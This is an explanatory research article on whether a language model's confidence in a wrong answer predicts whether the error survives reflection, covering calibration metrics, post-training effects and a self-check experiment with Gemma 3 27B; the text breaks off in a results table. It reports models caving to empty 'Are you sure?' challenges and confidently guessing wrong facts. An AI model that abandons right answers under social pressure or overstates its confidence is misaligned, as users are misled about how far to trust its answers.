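# Does a language model's confidence in a wrong answer predict whether the error survives reflection?

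## Confidence, reflection and how each is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Such models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and some of their answers are wrong. Two easy ways to guard against errors without looking anything up are to ask the model how sure it is and to ask it to look at the answer again. Research on the first is called confidence estimation or calibration, and research on the second is mostly called self-correction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue that self-correction researchers have studied whether models can improve their answers but skipped the prior question of whether a model's own confidence predicts the outcome.

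*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains its grading rules with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst, and "Virgil van Dijk" is one of the paper's examples of a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "Virgil van Dijk" and, when asked, puts its confidence at 95%. The user then asks, "Are you sure?" The model may repeat van Dijk, switch to Weghorst, or name a third player such as Memphis Depay. Does the 95% help predict which of these happens? And if the model had answered "Weghorst" at 95%, would it have been any more likely to keep its answer?

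How well a model's confidence predicts whether a wrong answer survives reflection depends largely on the measure of confidence and on how the user asks the model to review its answer. A natural expectation is that a more confident model will change its answer less often.

### Three readings of confidence

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts methods for estimating confidence into four families by whether they use the output probabilities, the model's own words, the agreement among repeated answers or the network's internal states. The first three families use the model's outputs.

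Token-level confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its answer while producing it. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random. Token-level confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the answer can be a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) labels each option with a letter and uses the probability of that letter.

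Free text is harder. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows: at 0.8 per token, a two-token answer has probability 0.64 and a five-token answer 0.33. Kumaran and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms,

$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the $k$-th of them, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, takes the exponential of the same kind of mean, which brings it back to a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.8 for both answers. Averaging does nothing about paraphrase, however. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but as strings they compete for probability. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep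 learning* (2026) describes the result as a mixture of linguistic variation and real uncertainty about meaning.

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal rating that a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Wei and colleagues request a best guess together with a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues offer ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), which tests models on dosing questions about over-the-counter medicines, uses a whole number from 1 to 10. Stated confidence can be collected even when a model's probabilities are hidden from outsiders, which is why *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) studies it. However, the rating is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities that produced the answer.

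P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, combines stated confidence with token probability. They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to "True". The question is similar to the one used for stated confidence, but the measure is the token probability of the model's verdict, not of the answer.

Sampling agreement is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree with one another. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1, a setting at which tokens are drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities, and took the frequency of the most common answer. They grouped answers by matching strings. A more elaborate method, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits to Kuhn and colleagues, groups two answers together when each implies the other, so "van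 Dijk" and "Virgil van Dijk" count as the same answer. Neither method checks answers against an answer key, so a model that wrongly names van Dijk all 100 times still has perfect agreement.

The football question shows how measures of confidence can differ for the same answer. Suppose the model gives probability 0.35 to the exact reply "Virgil van Dijk", 0.20 to "Van Dijk", 0.05 to longer sentences that name him, 0.30 to Weghorst and 0.10 to everything else. Token-level confidence in the reply, before any correction for length, is 0.35. Sampling agreement, with the variants grouped, is about 0.60. Stated confidence is 0.95. The values differ because token-level confidence measures the probability of one exact string, sampling agreement measures how often the model gives one meaning rather than another, and stated confidence is a rating the model produces on request.

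*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives a real case of the same kind. DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose whether looking straight ahead or into sunlight helps a person who feels a sneeze coming but cannot sneeze. Its repeated answers agreed on the right option. But it also hedged with phrases such as "I think", and the confidence score the researchers computed from its wording was far lower than the level of agreement among its answers.

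There is a structural reason to expect such gaps. Kumaran and colleagues point out that under greedy decoding, token-level confidence is by definition highest for the answer the model chose, though strictly this is true only of each token at its own step. The probabilities the model used to choose van Dijk therefore cannot also show that he is the wrong choice. When the model rates a finished answer, it processes the question and the complete answer together, and can reach a different result.

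### Calibration, and why it differs from ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are right. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. To condense the match into one number, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

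$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers overall. An invented model that answers 100 questions might produce this table, in which all the answers within a bin have the same confidence:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
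| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.13. Confidence differs from accuracy by 13 percentage points on average.

The figure has well-known weaknesses. It drops the sign of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes. It also depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a bin holds ten answers at 0.82 and ten at 0.98, and nine of each ten are right, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90 and the gap is zero, although each group is off by 0.08. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves more generally that binning understates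 the true error.

The Brier score is calculated without bins. It is the mean of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the actual chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. The invented model scores about 0.18. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which elicits stated confidence on four-option questions, uses a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% each time. A model that gets 68 out of 100 questions right can therefore be so overconfident that it scores only slightly better than this baseline.

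AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the answers by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,485 of them and ties in 516, so the AUROC is 0.80.

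This model is overconfident in every bin but still ranks its answers fairly well, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Replacing 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 with 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90 would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.80. A model that stated 99% for all its right answers and 98% for all its wrong ones would rank them perfectly, but its confidences would be useless to anyone who took them at face value. Conversely, a model that stated 68% for all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

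A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a threshold that the study sets. With a threshold of 0.9, the invented model makes five such errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some, because it would be wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. ECE and AUROC, as computed above, don't measure what happens to these errors when the user asks again.

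### Kinds of second look

Reflection, in the broad sense, is any second look at an answer the model has already given. The mildest way to prompt it is simply to ask again, as Tran does with the message "Again, briefly." Another of Tran's messages requests a new answer but tells the model to keep the old one unless it is sure it was wrong, so the wording already favours keeping it.

In a self-check, the model judges its own answer without new information or social pressure. Kumaran and colleagues show the model the question and its earlier answer, have it output Y or N for correct or incorrect, and then ask what it believes the correct answer is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use a longer routine in which the model answers, reviews its answer in writing, and answers again with the review in view. They call this intrinsic self-correction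 to distinguish it from correction with feedback from people, tools or other models, and the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) makes the same distinction. Outside information can enter a self-check unnoticed. Huang and colleagues point to earlier procedures that used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

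An empty challenge adds pressure but gives no reason. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around such challenges, including "Are you sure?" and "I don't think so, are you sure?" Only the second expresses disagreement. Two of their other messages are borderline cases. In one, the user reports that a teacher called the answer wrong, and in the other, the user claims a doctorate in linguistics. Neither offers an argument about the question itself, but both appeal to someone's authority, which the model could treat as evidence.

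When users give contrary advice or evidence, they supply content. Tran separates two parts of such a message: the speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) and the payload, an answer string that may be correct or a plausible wrong one. This separation matters for interpreting the results because a model that says "Weghorst" after the user writes "I think it was Weghorst" may have recognised the right name or copied the last name it saw. Evidence raises a similar issue, since a retrieved sentence may or may not contain the answer.

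In continued reasoning, a model can reconsider its answer without being sent a second message. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply. A candidate answer can appear partway through, and the model may then confirm, question or replace it. Because the working is not divided into turns, researchers have to decide where the first answer occurs.

### Persistent and uncorrected errors

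After any of these second looks, the football question can end in several ways:

| First answer | Second answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk | Van Dijk | Persistent error, and so also uncorrected |
| Van Dijk | Depay | Uncorrected error, but not persistent |
| Van Dijk | Weghorst | Correction |
| Weghorst | Van Dijk | Cave |
| Weghorst | Weghorst | Right answer kept |

The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after reflection, and the cave rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. An error is persistent if the model gives the same wrong answer again, and uncorrected if its second answer is also wrong, whether or not it matches the first. If a model changes its answer from van Dijk to Depay and both are wrong, the error is not persistent, but it is uncorrected and the user still has a wrong answer.

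Studies classify these outcomes differently. Huang and colleagues count changes from one wrong answer to another separately. Tran uses "persistent" for any item that is wrong at both turns, which includes the Depay row. Laban and colleagues record a flip whenever the answer changes. Flipping a wrong answer always corrects it on a task with two labels, but may produce another wrong answer when there are four options. An "I don't know" at the second turn fits none of the rows, and Wei and colleagues grade such replies as "not attempted".

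Even deciding whether two answers are the same requires a rule. Exact string matching would count "Virgil van Dijk" and "Van Dijk" as different answers. Tran's main scoring method accepts any reply that contains the correct answer, and he concedes that it credits a reply that mentions the correct name but rejects it.

With the outcomes fixed, AUROC can address the question about van Dijk directly. Calculated on the errors alone, it measures how often an error that the model repeats had higher confidence than an error that it drops. The invented model made 15 errors at 0.55 confidence, 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.95. If it repeated 3, 6 and 4 of them respectively, the AUROC for persistence would be 0.74. If it repeated the same share at every level, the AUROC would be 0.5, and confidence would not predict which errors survive. The ECE of 0.13 and the AUROC of 0.80 for telling right answers from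 wrong ones would be the same in both cases.

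## How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The invented model above had an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.80. For real models, researchers have reported calibration errors from about 0.03 to above 0.8, depending on how the model was trained, how hard the questions were and how confidence was measured.

### Temperature scaling and early language-model results

Calibration became a concern for neural networks before chat assistants existed. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the miscalibration of classifiers had grown worse even as their error rates fell, and they traced the change to larger networks and newer training methods. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy they tried, was often also the most effective. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each option $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a single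 number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For scores of 4, 2 and 1, a $T$ of 1 gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and a $T$ of 2 gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Researchers pick the $T$ that makes the right answers most probable on data held back from training. The highest score stays highest at any $T$, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this method to compare models, because differences in their overall confidence can hide other trends. Its review of earlier work notes that calibration gets worse when test data differ from training data, so a $T$ fitted on trivia may not suit medical questions.

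In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the larger language models they tested had well-calibrated token-level confidence on multiple-choice and true/false questions, provided the questions were suitably formatted. P(True) also did well across varied tasks, and improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. They also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, before it proposed one. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated.

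### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate responses and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI sorted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D into bins and checked how often the options in each bin were right. The probabilities generally matched these frequencies before post-training, but this match, called calibration, was significantly worse afterwards.

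GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, and RLHF greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) replicated the loss of calibration with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

Why would a model be calibrated before post-training? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an argument from the quantity that pretraining minimises. This is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts $x$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's probability for the text. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model puts a total probability of $\hat p(A)$ on the set, and the set makes up a share $p(A)$ of the training distribution.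 Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The loss changes by

$$\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log s,$$

which has slope $\hat p(A) - p(A)$ at $s = 1$. If the model puts 30% of its probability on these texts and they make up 20% of the data, the slope is 0.10, and a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss has no such gap. As Kalai and colleagues note, this is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it holds at a single threshold.

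A model calibrated in this way can still be inaccurate. The same paper proves a lower bound on the errors of base models for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Reward-based training and cross-entropy training favour different probabilities. Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions, and that the model cannot tell these from the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model instead earns one point for each right answer. If it says "Yes" with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the training pushes the model towards certainty about an answer that is right only 60% of the time. In *Know When You're Wrong*,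 Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue along these lines that reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities towards 0 and 1. They extend the argument to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected one.

They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught it to imitate correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made an answer more probable if it scored above the average of a group of attempts. The third method was DPO. On four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label as a share of the probability of all permitted labels. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA, with and without retrieved documents), it was a variant of P(True): the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes"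 and "No" together when the model judged its own answer. These are the averages over all seven tasks:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly helped. The paper's abstract also claims that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its figures only partly support this. ECE fell under both methods, which is an improvement, and AUROC fell only under DPO, which is a decline. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since an overconfident model's accuracy moves closer to its stated confidence when it gets more answers right. If confidence had stayed the same, the extra accuracy would have lowered ECE by about 0.024 for GRPO and 0.031 for DPO. ECE actually fell by 0.028 and 0.046,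 so higher accuracy explains most of GRPO's improvement but only about two-thirds of DPO's. The released model had also already been trained with GRPO. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning harmed calibration.

Another experiment in the same paper shows the sharpening clearly. The released model looked up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so just 5.6% of the answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. After SFT, that share was about 82%. The released model got 45.8% of these questions wrong without documents, and at most 30.6% of its answers had a confidence below 0.9.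 Therefore, at least 15.2% of all its answers, or about a third of its mistakes, were wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Before fine-tuning, the vast majority of answers had a confidence near 1. SFT lowered the ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on a content-moderation task. GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT did but left confidences clustered near 1.

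However, SFT does not always improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in a generated text, and finds that it rises from one round of fine-tuning to the next for most outputs, whether or not their quality improves. The conflict probably comes from different ways of measuring confidence. When a model learns to produce a single label, its probability for that label can come to match how often the label is right. Learning to produce longer text also makes the model more certain of its wording, which raises the average log-probability even if the model is no more confident in its answer.

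Even the choice between two token-level measures can change a result. For Gemma-3-4B, another small open model, Xie and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.538, barely better than guessing, from the raw probabilities of the label or verdict. Dividing those probabilities by the total probability of the permitted labels or verdicts raised the AUROC to 0.748, but made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

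### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used this rule.

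They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, whereas one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

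The argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it would then claim to be 95% sure, because a benchmark that counts only right answers does not score stated confidence. A model could guess a birthday and rate the guess at 1% without lowering its score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers do not generally measure calibration, so their training does not preserve it. That makes confidence likely to drift, but something else, such as the sharpening effect of rewards, must explain why it drifts upward.

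### Stated confidence and reasoning models

If post-training makes token probabilities less reliable, a model's own rating of its confidence may be a better guide to whether its answer is right. *Just Ask for Calibration* tested this on factual recall questions and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token-level confidence for several closed models, though results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. Asking for the answer and rating together sometimes produced drastically different calibration from asking for the rating in a second step. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* also evaluated ways of eliciting confidence.

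Overconfidence remained a persistent fault of stated confidence, according to Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, who looked at whether reasoning models do better. They compared six such models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same underlying models. Each model worked through a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The questions came from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and from mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two harder multiple-choice tests. In 33 of 36 comparisons the reasoning model had better calibration on every measure used. The count deserves some caution, since the paper's tables print identical rows for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, probably through a copying error. Two of the other pairs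 did as follows on the factual questions:

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4-0414 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1-0414 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |

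Greater accuracy cannot explain the improvement, because both reasoning models answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than the models they were paired with. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was two-thirds lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher. Its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy but hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-Z1 improved on both measures.

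Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings more widely, though it rarely went below 55%. On the multiple-choice tests, some non-reasoning models got a misleadingly high AUROC by using just two confidence levels. They tended to give 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest one.

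Yoon and colleagues traced the gains to the reasoning itself. They cut the models' written working short at successive points and asked each time for an answer and a confidence rating. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models' working progressed, but non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. They also edited the working of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model rate its answer again. Removing the passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only the passage in which it assessed its own confidence raised its ECE to just 0.063. Adding three worked examples of this style of thinking to the prompt also improved the calibration of non-reasoning models.

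Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model's confidence less well calibrated (ECE rose to 0.109) but better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose to 0.837). The model now almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and it was usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%.

However, when Yoon and colleagues made the reasoning models keep thinking by adding "Wait," to the end of their working, calibration did not necessarily improve further. A reasoning model states its confidence after it has already had a chance to reconsider its answer, so that confidence is partly a product of reflection. This makes it harder to use confidence to predict the effect of further reflection.

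### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely reported calibration figures for leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Models give each answer with a stated confidence from 0% to 100%. The test uses the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each confidence bin, averages the squares weighted by bin size, and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. The invented model from the previous section has an RMS error of 0.16 and an ECE of 0.13.

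According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, all models measured at the test's launch in early 2025 had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. In April, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. The best entry on the leaderboard of 7 August 2025 had an accuracy of 25.3%, the figure the University of Sydney (2026) gives for GPT-5. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026.

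| Date | Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | All models at launch | below 10% | above 80% |
| August 2025 | Best entry (probably GPT-5) | 25.3% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |

Accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* has risen further since February 2026. Artificial Analysis' page for the test lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, so the calibration figures from February cover models that no longer score highest.

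Higher accuracy alone could produce a fall in calibration error like the one from above 80% to about 50%. A model that states 95% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 90% when it gets 5% of the questions right, and of 49% when it gets 46% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could have achieved its result this way, without ever expressing doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 must have stated lower confidence for at least some answers. Its accuracy was 34.4% and its RMS calibration error was 46%, and since the average gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the RMS error, its average stated confidence was at most about 80%. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration error. On the August 2025 leaderboard, two entries with accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% had calibration errors of 72% and 34%.

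The choice of questions also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary ones. Scale AI sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident if it were tested only on questions it had answered wrongly at 90% confidence, because its accuracy on them would be 0%. Scale AI did not use later models to select the questions, but they may make many of the same mistakes as the models it did use.

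Some answers are marked wrong because the test itself is faulty. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in the test, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49% on the full set. On the revised questions alone, it fell from 74% to 45%, while accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9%. A faulty answer key also affects studies of reflection, because a model that rightly stands by its answer is counted as making a persistent error.

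People can judge their own knowledge better than models can, at least in a quiz. *GRACE* (2025) compares models with human teams on questions that reveal clues one at a time, and penalises confident wrong answers given before people have worked out the right one. The top human teams were both more accurate and better calibrated than the models.

### Why calibration does not settle persistence

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and that 900 are right. It is perfectly calibrated at this level. A user now asks it to look at every answer again. Here are three models that fit the description and react differently:

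| Model | Right answers kept (of 900) | Errors kept (of 100) | All answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| C | 820 | 100 | 920 |

Before the second look, the three models have the same calibration. Model A repeats all its answers, so all its errors are persistent. Model B revises 80 of its 100 errors. It ends with 980 right answers if all the revisions are correct, and still has 900 if each replaces one wrong answer with another. Model C abandons 80 right answers, keeps all its errors and ends with 820 right.

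Calibration concerns the probability that an answer is right, given the model's confidence in it. Persistence concerns the probability that the model keeps an answer, given its confidence and the fact that the answer is wrong. For a model that is calibrated at confidence $c$, the share of answers it keeps is

$$P(\text{kept} \mid c) = c\,P(\text{kept} \mid \text{right}, c) + (1-c)\,P(\text{kept} \mid \text{wrong}, c).$$

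When a calibrated model reports confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ of its answers are right and $1-c$ are wrong, but calibration doesn't determine how often it changes either kind. At 90% confidence, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so a study that reports only how often a model changes its confident answers mostly measures what happens to the right ones. Models B and C both keep 92% of their answers, although one corrects its errors and the other abandons right answers.

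Temperature scaling makes the same point in practice. An engineer can apply it to the probabilities a model reports and bring the ECE close to zero without changing a single first or second answer. (If the model also draws its answers from the scaled probabilities, a higher temperature makes them more varied, which affects right and wrong answers alike.)

Calibration determines how many errors there are at a given level of confidence. Of 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 100 wrong. If it gets 400 wrong instead, a tendency to stand by confident answers does four times as much harm. But calibration does not show whether an error involves a fact the model never learned or a slip on a question it usually gets right. On reflection, the model has much more relevant knowledge to draw on if the error was a slip.

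A model's confidence can also change without its answer changing. In one example, Yoon and colleagues interrupt R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning at different points, and it gives the right answer, "Cleisthenes", every time. Its stated confidence falls as it considers Pericles and rises again as it rejects him. A wrong answer could survive the same process. A model's confidence on a second look may also partly reflect who seems to have given the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user.

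Some confidence measures predict the result of some kinds of reflection almost by definition. Sampling agreement, for example, predicts whether a model will repeat an answer when the user asks the question again in a new conversation, because the new answer is just another sample. A model that names van Dijk in 60% of its sampled answers will name him again about 60% of the time. This no longer holds once the first answer is visible in the conversation. Similarly, the confidence that Xie and colleagues measured on TriviaQA is the model's own verdict in a self-check, so a model asked whether an answer is correct would almost always endorse one that scored above 0.9. About a third or more of Qwen3-4B's errors scored that high. Token-level confidence in the original answer is not tied to the self-check verdict by definition.

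## Experiments in which a model checks its own answer

To tell models A, B and C apart, researchers have to record a language model's confidence, have it check its answers, and count how many right and wrong answers it keeps. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and repeated most of the experiment with a smaller model and on a different task. Their study is the most direct test of whether confidence predicts which errors survive a self-check.

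### Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions

The experiment used 7,227 questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question without explaining its reasoning, usually in one to three tokens, and rated its confidence. It then checked its answer in new prompts that left out the rating. Gemma marked the answer Y or N, and the prompt that then asked for the correct answer included that verdict.

Gemma used greedy decoding throughout, so any change of answer came from the new prompts rather than random sampling. Kumaran and colleagues chose trivia questions because the model would have no written working to recheck. To correct an answer, it had to use knowledge it had not used the first time.

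GPT-4o graded both answers because Gemma's second answers were often long and hedged. Its grades agreed with exact string matching for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers, so the number of corrections depends somewhat on the grading method.

The self-check helped a little. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's verdict was Y for 98% of its right answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones. The 1,764 errors in the analysis divide as follows:

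| Verdict on the wrong answer | Errors | Answer changed | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (incorrect) | 540 | 528 | 12 |
| Y (correct) | 1,224 | 328 | 896 |
| All errors | 1,764 | 856 | 908 |

(These counts put the share of endorsed errors at 69%, one point above the figure in the paper's main text.)

About half of the errors, 51%, were persistent. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, so it corrected roughly 285 errors. About 1,480 errors, or 84%, remained uncorrected, including about 570 where Gemma swapped one wrong answer for another. The change in accuracy fits this estimate, since 3.7% of 7,227 questions is a net gain of about 267 right answers, and Gemma also turned a few right answers into wrong ones.

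### What confidence predicted among the errors

Over all answers, the two measures of confidence were about equally good at separating right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token-level confidence. Among the errors alone they behaved very differently:

| Measure | Verdict (1,764 errors) | Answer changed or kept (1,764 errors) | New answer right or wrong (856 changed errors) |
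|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.524 |
| Strength of the verdict | – | 0.907 | 0.531 |

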